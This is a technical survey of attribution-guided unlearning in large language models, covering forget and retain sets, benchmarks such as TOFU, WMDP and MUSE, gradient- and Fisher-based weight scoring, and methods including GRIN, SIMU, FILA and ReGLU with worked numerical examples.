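# Attribution-guided unlearning in large language models: choosing which weights to change while keeping the model useful

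## The task: removing content from a trained model and keeping the rest

Machine unlearning is the removal of specified content from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the content may be one person's private details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. In attribution-guided unlearning methods, practitioners estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the unwanted content, then change only the parts with the highest estimates while limiting how much the model's other abilities decline.

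In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) further trained language models with one and seven billion parameters on text about invented people, until the models could answer questions about many of those people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. For a single person, the task is to stop the seven-billion-parameter model from giving out her phone number, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about everyone else.

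The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given text. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use the average

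$$\ell(x,w) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log P_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the question with its answer and $w$ stands for the weights. If the model gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.31. If both probabilities fall to 0.01, it is about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight whose gradient is 0.2 moves by two millionths. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually on a much smaller body of text. Most unlearning of language models is fine-tuning with an objective that rewards worse predictions on some examples and unchanged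 predictions on the rest.

The examples whose content the model should no longer be able to produce form the forget set, $D_f$. The retain set, $D_r$, holds the examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(D_f;\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(D_r;\theta),$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, a forget loss $\ell_f$, a retain loss $\ell_r$, and a number $\lambda$ that sets how heavily damage to the retained behaviour counts.

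The standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, made this precise. If $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, exact unlearning requires

$$U(A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where the symbol means "equal in distribution". The comparison is between distributions because training is random: the starting weights and the order of the examples differ from run to run. Two models with different weights may therefore come from the same data, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out. They also explain why nobody can simply subtract an example's contribution. Every update after the model first meets an example depends on that example in some implicit way.

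Retraining a large language model without the unwanted content is usually too expensive, and Jia and colleagues add that it is hard to find every training document that carries that content. Practitioners therefore use approximate unlearning, which aims to come close to the retrained model at a small fraction of the cost. Often they have no retrained model to compare with. Maini and colleagues get around this by adding the unwanted content during fine-tuning, so they can produce a reference model with a second, short fine-tuning run without it on two graphics processors. This setup is somewhat less realistic, since a model may not store content from a brief last stage of training the way it stores content from pretraining.

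### Removing data, knowledge or a capability

People use the word "unlearning" for three aims, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

A patient who withdraws a medical record wants its influence on the model removed. To show that this has happened, the unlearned model must match the reference model retrained without the record. It is not enough that the model doesn't reproduce the record. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests for removal with membership inference, an attack that uses statistics such as the loss to guess whether an example was in the training data. An unusually low loss on the record reveals that it was. An unusually high loss does too, because a model never trained on the record would have an ordinary loss on it. Aggressive unlearning can therefore reveal that the record was used in training, which the patient wanted to hide.

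Removing a piece of knowledge is different because the same fact may appear in many documents. If a hundred pages give a politician's birthplace, a reference model perfectly retrained without one of them will still answer a question about it. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, and limit their study to the equivalent of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The test for removed knowledge is whether the model still answers questions about it in new wordings. Lee and colleagues score this separately from verbatim recall, because a model that fails to continue a page of a novel may still answer questions about its plot.

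A capability is a still broader target, because no list of documents defines it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aim to remove expertise that could help with biological or cyber attacks. Their forget set is only a sample, so unlearning it must also remove hazardous knowledge that the sample leaves out. They therefore keep the test questions out of the unlearning data. They also withhold 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and find that two models score about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, at least for other questions of the same kind. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out a plan.

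### Building the forget and retain sets

Most of the research relies on a few benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models. Researchers also use MMLU, a general exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), to check utility, meaning performance on everything outside the forget set.

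| Benchmark | Contents | To forget | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 4,000 question–answer pairs, 20 on each of 200 invented authors | 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%) | The other authors; separate questions on real authors and world facts |
| WMDP | 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (3,668 in the later public release) | Hazardous knowledge; the training text is biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub | General ability; the training text is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
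| MUSE | BBC news articles from after August 2023; the Harry Potter novels; questions on both | 0.8 million tokens of news; the novels | 1.6 million tokens of other news; a Harry Potter fan wiki |
| MMLU | 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law; guessing scores 25% | Nothing | General knowledge |

TOFU uses fictitious authors so that experimenters know exactly where each fact appeared in the model's training data. When Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to invent these authors without further instructions, it placed most of the birth years in the 1970s and filled the book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". They then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. Boglioni and colleagues include only people whose details the trained model reproduces in their forget and retain sets, since nobody can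 test the removal of something the model never learned.

Outside a benchmark, someone has to choose the forget and retain sets, and overlap between them causes problems. If the forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, an example that appears in both sets with equal weight contributes the gradients $-\nabla\ell$ and $+\nabla\ell$, which cancel, so the example has no effect. Partial overlap is more common and harder to see. In MUSE's book task, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki that necessarily repeats much of their plot, so a method must remove the books while keeping many of the facts in them. These goals are compatible if the method only has to stop verbatim copying, but they nearly contradict each other if it also has to remove the knowledge.

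A retain set far from the forget set avoids this problem but fails to protect knowledge close to the target. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts to retain, but they found that their unlearning method, CUT, worked better with clearly different content, because similar text taught the model the removed material again. They used Wikitext instead. On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy dropped steeply on the MMLU subjects nearest to the target, virology and computer security, and the model lost introductory knowledge of both. An average over 57 subjects hides such losses. If all subjects count equally, two of them can lose 25 points each and lower the average by less than one point.

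Maini and colleagues measured how this kind of damage spreads. They removed 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B with a method that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Scores dropped sharply on the retained invented authors as well as the forgotten ones, dropped less on real authors, and barely changed on world facts. They call this knowledge entanglement and suggest using text close in meaning to the forget set as the retain set, though Li and colleagues did the opposite in practice. Close text protects the related knowledge that most needs protection, but it may also contain some of the content meant to be removed, so the balance depends on how cleanly the two can be separated. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines harmless text from the same field with general text.

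Even a well-chosen retain set is only a sample of the data a model should keep, because storage limits, privacy or lack of access often rule out using all of it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) accounts for this by holding 400 of TOFU's retained examples out of the unlearning run and using them only for evaluation. Otherwise, a good retain score may only reflect training on the same examples during unlearning.

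### From deletion requests to selected weights

The field began with people who wanted their data deleted. Ginart and colleagues open their paper with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. European data-protection law gives individuals a right to erasure, but deleting a row from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), their learning algorithm used a small number of sums computed from the data, so removing an example meant updating the sums.

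Neural networks cannot be reduced to a few sums, so Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into shards, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' predictions by voting. A deletion request then requires retraining only one model. On two simple tasks, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, though starting from a pretrained network reduced the drop to about two points. The scheme has to be in place before training starts, so it does not help with a language model that already exists.

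Work on image models then turned from the data to the weights. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) showed that pruning a classifier first, by deleting many of its weights, brings approximate unlearning closer to exact unlearning. *SalUn* (2023) kept all the weights but updated only those with large gradients on the forget set. Meanwhile, researchers on knowledge editing were trying to rewrite single facts in language models by changing a few chosen layers. WAGLE combined these approaches in 2024. Jia and colleagues began by letting unlearning update only the weights that a standard pruning method would keep, but forgetting got sharply worse as that selection shrank. Pruning scores measure each weight's general value to the model and don't take the forget set into account.

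### What a transformer layer contains

Choosing which weights to change requires some idea of what they do. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (also called a feed-forward layer). The model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers at every token position. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of "her phone number is" can include information from the name earlier in the sentence. The MLP then processes each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector, which then goes to the next layer.

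Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of MLPs on which much of the later work relies. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ is a key, which responds to some pattern in the input. The matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is a value, which pushes the output towards certain next tokens. Researchers call a key and its value together an MLP neuron. The function $f$ typically sets negative numbers to zero. For the input $x=(1,2)$ and the keys $(3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the dot products are 3, 2 and −1. Here $f$ sets the −1 to zero, so the output is $3v_1+2v_2$. Changing $v_1$ would alter this output and the output for every other input that activates $k_1$.

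In the standard design, the MLP holds about $8d^2$ weights per layer and attention about $4d^2$, so MLPs hold about two-thirds of each layer's weights. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value memories per layer and sampled 160 keys. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern in the texts that most activated each key, such as phrases ending in a time range or passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, the two almost never matched.

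Their results also count against picturing one fact in one neuron. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, add an argument from capacity. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, one fact per neuron would cost 2,048 weights per fact, and the cost would rise with the width of the model. Language models pack facts more densely than that picture allows. Garcia and colleagues construct an MLP that reaches the best possible scaling by adding all the facts into the same output matrix,

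$$B = \sum_{j} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^{\top},$$

where $\phi(k_j)$ is the MLP's internal response to key $k_j$. Deleting fact $j$ exactly from such a matrix means subtracting its own term, and that changes nearly every entry. This is a construction, and trained models may arrange their facts differently. But it shows that efficient storage and storage in a few private weights can pull in opposite directions.

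### The localization hypothesis

Restricting the update takes one change to the training rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla L).$$

Here $L$ is the unlearning objective and $m$ is a mask, a list with a one for each weight that may change and a zero for each that stays frozen; $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Researchers hope that the unwanted content sits in few weights, so that freezing the others protects everything else. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a hypothesis, and it needs testing. The approach can fail even if the content is concentrated, because the same weights may serve other purposes or the scoring method may pick the wrong ones.

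Earlier research left it largely unsettled where a model stores what it has memorized. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues review studies of image classifiers that reach conflicting conclusions. Two report that memorized examples are stored in the last layers, while a third reports that they are scattered through the whole network. For language models, Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one attribution method against the weights selected by another shows only whether the two methods agree. They therefore chose the location in advance. While training on each group of invented people, they let only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights change, so that they would know which weights stored the phone numbers.

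## Scoring weights by their gradients

A mask requires an attribution score for every weight, which estimates how much that weight contributes to the unwanted content. The most direct way to compute a score is to set that weight to zero, run the forget set through the model again and record how much the predictions worsen. A model with seven billion weights would need seven billion runs. Gradients approximate all those results at once, because one forward and one backward pass per example give the gradient for every weight.

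Let $L_f$ be the ordinary training loss on the forget set, which is low as long as the model reproduces the content. (With its sign reversed, it is the simplest forget loss.) Let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to the weight $\theta_i$. A Taylor expansion predicts what happens when that weight goes to zero and the others stay as they are:

$$L_f(\theta_i \to 0) - L_f(\theta) = -\theta_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^2 H_{ii} - \dots$$

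Here $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Keeping only the first term gives the score $|\theta_i g_i|$, or weight times gradient. If the weight is 0.8 and its gradient is −0.2, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.16, so the weight helps the model recall the content. If the gradient is +0.2, removing the weight should lower the loss by the same amount, so the weight hinders recall. Both cases get the same score because of the absolute value. This does little harm if unlearning then retrains the selected weights, but a method that zeroes them could make the model recall the content better.

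The approximation is accurate for small changes, but deleting a weight may not be a small change. It also scores each weight separately. If two weights are redundant, removing either one alone changes little, so both get low scores even though removing both would erase the content.

### Three weights, four scores

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the selected weights instead of deleting them, so they need a different score. A small step up the gradient, $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta g_i$, raises $L_f$ by about $\eta g_i^2$, whatever the size of the weight. Gradient magnitude, $|g_i|$, therefore ranks weights by how quickly fine-tuning them worsens the model's predictions on the forget set. Weight times gradient gives a weight of zero no score, even though training that weight may raise $L_f$ substantially.

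Gradients from different examples can cancel. If one forget example has a gradient of +0.3 for some weight and another has −0.3, the average is zero, although the weight matters to both. Squaring before averaging avoids this. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use the score

$$\hat F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

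which is 0.09 in this case. Statisticians know it as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. Near the minimum of the training loss, the true Fisher information approximates the second derivative that the first-order score drops, so it can still register a weight whose average gradient has fallen to zero. The full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a seven-billion-parameter model. Researchers compute only the diagonal and again ignore how weights interact. Squaring also discards the sign. *FIRM* (2026), a method for several parties who keep their data private, therefore uses Fisher scores only for each weight's sensitivity and takes the direction of change from the parties' own weight updates.

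None of these scores considers the retain set. The gradient ratio does:

$$r_i = \frac{|g_i^f|}{|g_i^r| + \epsilon},$$

where $g_i^f$ and $g_i^r$ are the gradients of the training loss on the forget and retain sets, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ratio has a simple interpretation. The step $\eta g_i^f$ raises the loss on the forget set by $\eta (g_i^f)^2$ and, if the two gradients have the same sign, raises the loss on the retain set by $\eta g_i^f g_i^r$. Dividing the first by the second gives $g_i^f/g_i^r$, the forgetting gained per unit of damage. If the signs differ, the step helps the retain set as well, but the ratio uses absolute values and misses this.

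The scores can disagree completely, as three invented weights show (with $\epsilon$ set to zero and all gradients positive):

| | Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Weight × gradient | Squared gradient | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.16** | 0.04 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.05 | **0.25** | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | **10** |

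Weight times gradient ranks A highest because the weight itself is large, even though A has the smallest forget gradient of the three. This ranking makes sense if the method deletes the weights it selects. Gradient magnitude and its square both rank B highest. B matters just as much to the retain set, so choosing it assumes that something else, such as a retain loss, will repair the damage. The ratio ranks C highest, and choosing C assumes that the retain set represents everything worth keeping. If the retain set leaves out an ability that depends on C, the score won't reflect the risk to that ability.

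Forgetting is also slower when C is changed instead of B. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on B raises the loss on both sets by 0.025, while one step on C raises it by 0.009 on the forget set and 0.0009 on the retain set. Matching the forgetting from one step on B therefore takes about three steps on C, and the further a weight moves, the less accurately its original gradient predicts the change in loss.

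### Integrated gradients for neurons

Scores for single weights add up to scores for neurons. Suppose an MLP neuron has activation $a$ and value vector $v$, so that it adds $a\,v$ to the layer's output. At one token position, summing weight times gradient over the entries of $v$ gives

$$\sum_j v_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

which is the first-order estimate for switching the neuron on.

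This estimate fails when the model already gives the right token a probability close to 1. Suppose that probability is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $a$ is 6. The probability is then 0.998, and a slight change in $a$ barely affects it, so the estimated rise in loss is only 0.015. Switching the neuron off would actually cut the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69, nearly fifty times the estimate. Models assign their highest probabilities to memorized text, so this problem is common in unlearning.

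Integrated gradients deal with it by raising the activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and averaging the gradients along the way. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, score neuron $k$ in layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{Att}(k,l) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i} \beta_i\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = \frac{j}{m}\beta_i},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the neuron's activation on sample $i$, $L_i$ is the loss on that sample and $m$ is the number of steps. As $m$ grows, the score approaches the loss with the neuron on minus the loss with it off. In the example, six steps give a size of 0.46 and sixty give 0.67, close to the true 0.69. The price is at least $m$ gradient computations per sample where the simpler scores need one.

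The formula as printed gives a negative score to a neuron that helps the model recall the content, because such a neuron lowers the loss. But SIMU selects the neurons with the highest scores, which makes sense only after reversing the sign or replacing the loss with the log-probability.

### What earlier methods did with the selected weights

Early selective methods differ as much in what they did to the chosen weights as in how they chose them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrank them. They worked on image classifiers and started from a crude rule, which was to zero every weight with a nonzero Fisher score on the forget set. This would wreck the model, because most weights qualify. Their actual method selects a weight only if its forget score exceeds $\alpha$ times its score on the whole training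 set, then multiplies it by

$$\beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\, 1\right).$$

This example uses $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, and treats the retain gradients in the table as those of the whole training set. Weight C has Fisher scores of 0.09 and 0.0009, a ratio of 100, so it shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002. Weight A has a ratio of 4, which is below $\alpha$, so it stays the same. The method involves no fine-tuning, and the owner can compute the training-set scores once and then discard the data. In the paper's tests, an earlier Fisher method, which added noise throughout the model, was 50 to 250 times slower.

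*SalUn*, short for saliency unlearning, retrains the selected weights. Its simplest version fine-tunes them on the forget images with random labels, so that the classifier unlearns the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this came within 0.2% of exact unlearning.

The Privacy Neuron Detector, which Agarwal and colleagues extend in SIMU, used integrated gradients to find neurons tied to private details in masked language models, which fill in blanks in text. In *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this family of methods as scoring the neurons behind particular tokens, such as a name or a phone number, and then setting those neurons' activations to zero. They object that this leaves the rest of the sentence in the model.

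### GRIN: a gradient ratio with added noise

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, built their method, GRIN, on the gradient ratio. It has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss on the forget set and on the retain set, both at the original weights.
2. Set $\epsilon$ to the 5th percentile of the retain gradients' sizes, and compute the ratio $r_i$ for every weight.
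3. Put the weights with the highest ratios into the mask. The candidate mask sizes are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of all weights.
4. Add Gaussian noise, with a variance between 0.0001 and 0.01, to the selected weights.
5. Fine-tune only those weights for five or ten passes through the data, with any unlearning objective.

The choice of $\epsilon$ matters because too small a value can give high scores to weights that hardly affect either set. For example, a weight with a forget gradient of 0.0001 and a retain gradient of 0.000001 has a ratio of 100, ten times that of C. With $\epsilon=0.02$, its score falls to 0.005, while C's is 6.

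Anjarlekar and Pombra add the noise because the model has already trained on both sets, so its loss is low, its gradients are small, and unlearning starts slowly. The noise moves the weights away from that point. Small gradients may also make the score less reliable, since it divides one of them by another.

In their two main tests, they removed 10% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B and hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. For TOFU, they trained the model to refuse the forget-set questions. For WMDP, the cybersecurity test, they used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the original text. Keyword accuracy is the share of key facts that appear in the model's answers. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP.

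| Weights changed | TOFU keywords, forget set | TOFU keywords, retain set | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.8% | 95.6% | 45% | 58.5% |
| All | 2.7% | 87.0% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| All, with noise | 1.7% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| Random mask | 2.7% | 86.6% | 34% | 58% |
| Largest forget gradients | 3.4% | 88.5% | 27.4% | 56.5% |
| Highest ratios, no noise | 1.6% | 93.3% | 28% | 57% |
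| Highest ratios, with noise (GRIN) | 1.5% | 93.3% | 26% | 57.7% |

The ratio clearly helps on TOFU, where it preserves about six points more of the retained facts than changing all the weights. The noise adds almost nothing on TOFU but more on WMDP, where the ratio alone performs about the same as changing all the weights.

The results were less favourable to GRIN when Anjarlekar and Pombra switched to gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. On WMDP, GRIN and full fine-tuning both scored 25.2% on cybersecurity and 58% on MMLU, and a random mask came within a point of both scores. On TOFU with the same objective, GRIN kept 77.8% of the keywords from the retain set, against 60% for full fine-tuning, but it also kept 57.7% of those from the forget set, against 31%. A gentler update of all the weights might also have forgotten less and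 done less damage.

Refusals also make the forgetting look deeper than it is. Anjarlekar and Pombra also measured the confidence the model assigns to the key facts when it scores the original answer. This fell only from 0.971 before unlearning to 0.948 after GRIN, even though the model had stopped giving the facts.

### Which unit to select, and how many

GRIN selects single weights, but a method can also select neurons, attention heads, weight matrices or layers. The backward pass produces gradients for all the weights anyway, so scoring larger units costs about the same. What changes is how finely the method can separate one piece of content from another. These are the numbers for Llama-2-7B:

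| Unit | Number in the model | Weights in each | Storage for the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.7 billion | 1 | 0.8 GB |
| MLP neuron | 352,256 | 12,288 | 44 kB |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 128 bytes |
| Weight matrix | 224 | 17 or 45 million | 28 bytes |
| Layer | 32 | 202 million | 4 bytes |

Choosing whole matrices or layers instead of single weights can save computing time during unlearning. If a whole matrix stays frozen, the software doesn't need to compute its weight gradients, and if the lowest trainable layer is the twentieth, the backward pass can stop there. A scattered mask of single weights saves little time, because the hardware processes entire matrices. It usually doesn't save memory either. The Adam optimizer stores two running averages for every weight in a trainable matrix, even if the mask blocks most of the updates. For seven billion weights at 32-bit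 precision, these averages take up about 56 GB.

MemFlex selects whole modules. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, designed it for cases where a model should forget some facts about a person and keep others, such as where J.K. Rowling lives and what she wrote. They replace the answers in the forget set with random ones, compute the gradient, repeat this five times and average. After doing the same for the retain set, they select the modules where the forget gradient is large and where

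$$\cos(G_f, G_r) = \frac{\langle G_f, G_r\rangle}{\|G_f\|\,\|G_r\|}$$

falls below a threshold. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case a small step along the forget gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged. This keeps the information about direction that ratios of absolute values lose. The thresholds are lenient, though. They lie between 0.92 and 0.96, so the rule excludes only modules whose two gradients are within about 23 degrees of each other. MemFlex took 11.76% less time per training step, and Tian and colleagues name selection at the level of neurons as the next refinement.

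SIMU, by Agarwal and colleagues, selects every neuron that scores above a fixed fraction of its layer's top score, so each layer contributes at least one. It then updates those neurons and all the attention projections, and freezes the rest. Its optimizer, Sophia, divides each step by an estimate of the loss's curvature. On the TOFU benchmark, Llama-2-7B answered 78% of the retained questions correctly after SIMU, against 72.25% after the same optimizer without the neuron mask, but it also still answered 20% of the questions it was meant to forget, against 10.25%. With the smaller OLMo-1B, SIMU forgot more than the unmasked version and retained slightly less. The clearest gain came on LUME, a benchmark of stories, fake personal details and real documents. Both methods brought the knowledge score on its forget set to zero, and on Llama-2-7B SIMU kept 0.71 on the retain set against 0.62. Since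 the comparison is with an unmasked update, some of that gain may come simply from changing fewer weights.

NeuMuter, a method by Hou and colleagues, selects neurons by training a multiplier for each MLP neuron instead of computing a gradient score. The model's weights stay frozen while the multipliers are trained to raise the loss on the forget set and switch off as few neurons as possible. A second objective protects general language ability by keeping the model's predictions the same on altered forget examples, in which a smaller language model has replaced some of the words. Training selects about 1% of the neurons, and the multipliers reduce their outputs. The method needs no retain set. On GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, it lowered average accuracy on classification tasks by 0.1%.

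These methods differ widely in how many units they change. NeuMuter turns down 1% of neurons, while GRIN's smallest mask covers 20% of the model. Anjarlekar and Pombra base their score on the idea that a sparse set of weights holds the content, yet they test masks of up to 80% and exclude larger ones only because those would be too much like full fine-tuning. The weights they select tend to be in the MLPs but are spread almost evenly across the layers. The best mask size also varied with the task, so each new request requires a search, which takes far more computing than scoring the weights. Scoring took 132 seconds, compared with 2,000 for ten passes of unlearning. But one full run with evaluation took about an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so trying four mask sizes takes about 32 GPU-hours, before tuning the learning rate or the noise.

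### Low-rank adapters instead of masks

A mask restricts which weights may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{out}\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{in}}.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The optimizer's memory shrinks in proportion. After training, the product of the adapter's two matrices can alter every entry of $W$, so training fewer numbers doesn't confine the change to a small part of the matrix.

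Reports conflict on how well this works. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes rank-8 adapters as preserving utility better, with slightly weaker forgetting in some cases. In Anjarlekar and Pombra's refusal test, LoRA left only 20.3% of the retained keywords, far worse than any mask, and with gradient difference it changed almost nothing. Cha and colleagues also found plain adapters too rigid. When they used gradient difference to remove memorized passages from GPT-Neo 2.7B, perplexity on general text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 10.4 to 17.9 with all weights trainable and to 61.1 with LoRA. Adapters on the attention part alone failed to forget enough within 20 passes, while adapters on the MLPs succeeded much more often.

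Their remedy, FILA, uses attribution to initialize the adapter. It divides each weight's Fisher score on the forget set by its score on the retain set, then chooses the starting values of $B$ and $A$ so that $BA$ reproduces the high-scoring parts of $W_0$. It subtracts this initial product from the frozen matrix, so the model starts out behaving as before, but training now acts on those parts. To compute the starting values quickly, FILA has to give all the weights in a row the same importance, which discards much of the detail in the scores.

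How much FILA helps depends on the loss used with it. In one experiment, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of weights. With a bounded loss that replaces each unwanted token with the next most likely one, FILA cut the passes needed from 17.8 to 10.3 and the final perplexity from 22.2 to 16.0. With gradient difference, it halved the passes but raised perplexity from 61.1 to 68.7, because it speeds up the damage along with the forgetting. Applying the bounded loss to all the weights gave an even lower perplexity of 10.7.

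### The objection from superposition

All these scores assume that some weights matter mostly to the forget set. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) doubt that there are enough such weights to be useful, because of superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so a single weight serves many features. A weight that is important to the forget set will then often be important to the retain set, or to general knowledge that neither set covers.

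Scoring weights individually can fail even when the forget and retain sets are easy to separate. Suppose a layer outputs the vector $(1,1)$ on the forget set and $(1,-1)$ on the retain set, and a neuron in the next layer receives it through two weights. The gradient of a weight is proportional to its input, so the two weights have equal-sized gradients on the forget set, and also on the retain set. Their forget-to-retain ratios are identical, so a mask based on those ratios cannot favour either weight. But changing both weights together, in the right proportion, affects the neuron's input only on the forget set. Adding 0.1 to each changes that input by 0.2 on the forget set and by zero on the retain set.

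Xiao and colleagues look for such directions in the layer's outputs, which they call representations. Their method, ReGLU, runs a sample of each set through the model and computes $\mathrm{Cov}_F$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_R$, the averages of $hh^{\top}$ over the output vectors $h$. It then forms

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\Delta = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Cov}_F - \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_R$$

and takes the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the directions in which the forget set varies a lot and the retain set little. In the example with $\beta=0.3$, the direction $(1,1)$ has eigenvalue 1.4 and $(1,-1)$ has −0.6, so the method picks the first. These eigenvectors, as the columns of a matrix $Q$, provide the adapter's starting values, $B=Q$ and $A=Q^{\top}W_0$. During training, an extra penalty $\|B^{\top}P\|_F^2$ discourages outputs along the main directions of the retain set, which form the columns of $P$.

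The comparison of ReGLU with FILA and VILA, a later refinement of FILA, included only models that kept at least 95% of their utility. For TOFU, the score is the logarithm of a p-value that measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained reference; values nearer zero are better. With the bounded loss on Llama-2-7B, ReGLU averaged −2.4 over the three forget-set sizes, against −6.9 for FILA and −7.2 for VILA. With gradient difference the gap was small, and FILA did better at forgetting 5% of the authors. On WMDP with gradient difference, average accuracy on biosecurity and cybersecurity fell from 54.6% to 35.1% with ReGLU and to 38.1% with VILA. ReGLU's starting values and its penalty both contributed to its result, since either one alone lowered accuracy only to about 40%.

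ReGLU also takes less compute to prepare than FILA. FILA needs gradients over the whole forget set, so its preparation took 0.71 GPU-hours for 1% of TOFU's authors and 23.32 for 10%. ReGLU needs only forward passes and an eigenvalue calculation, which took about half an hour in each case. A faster approximate version took 0.12 GPU-hours for 10% of the authors, and 0.29 on a model with 70 billion parameters.

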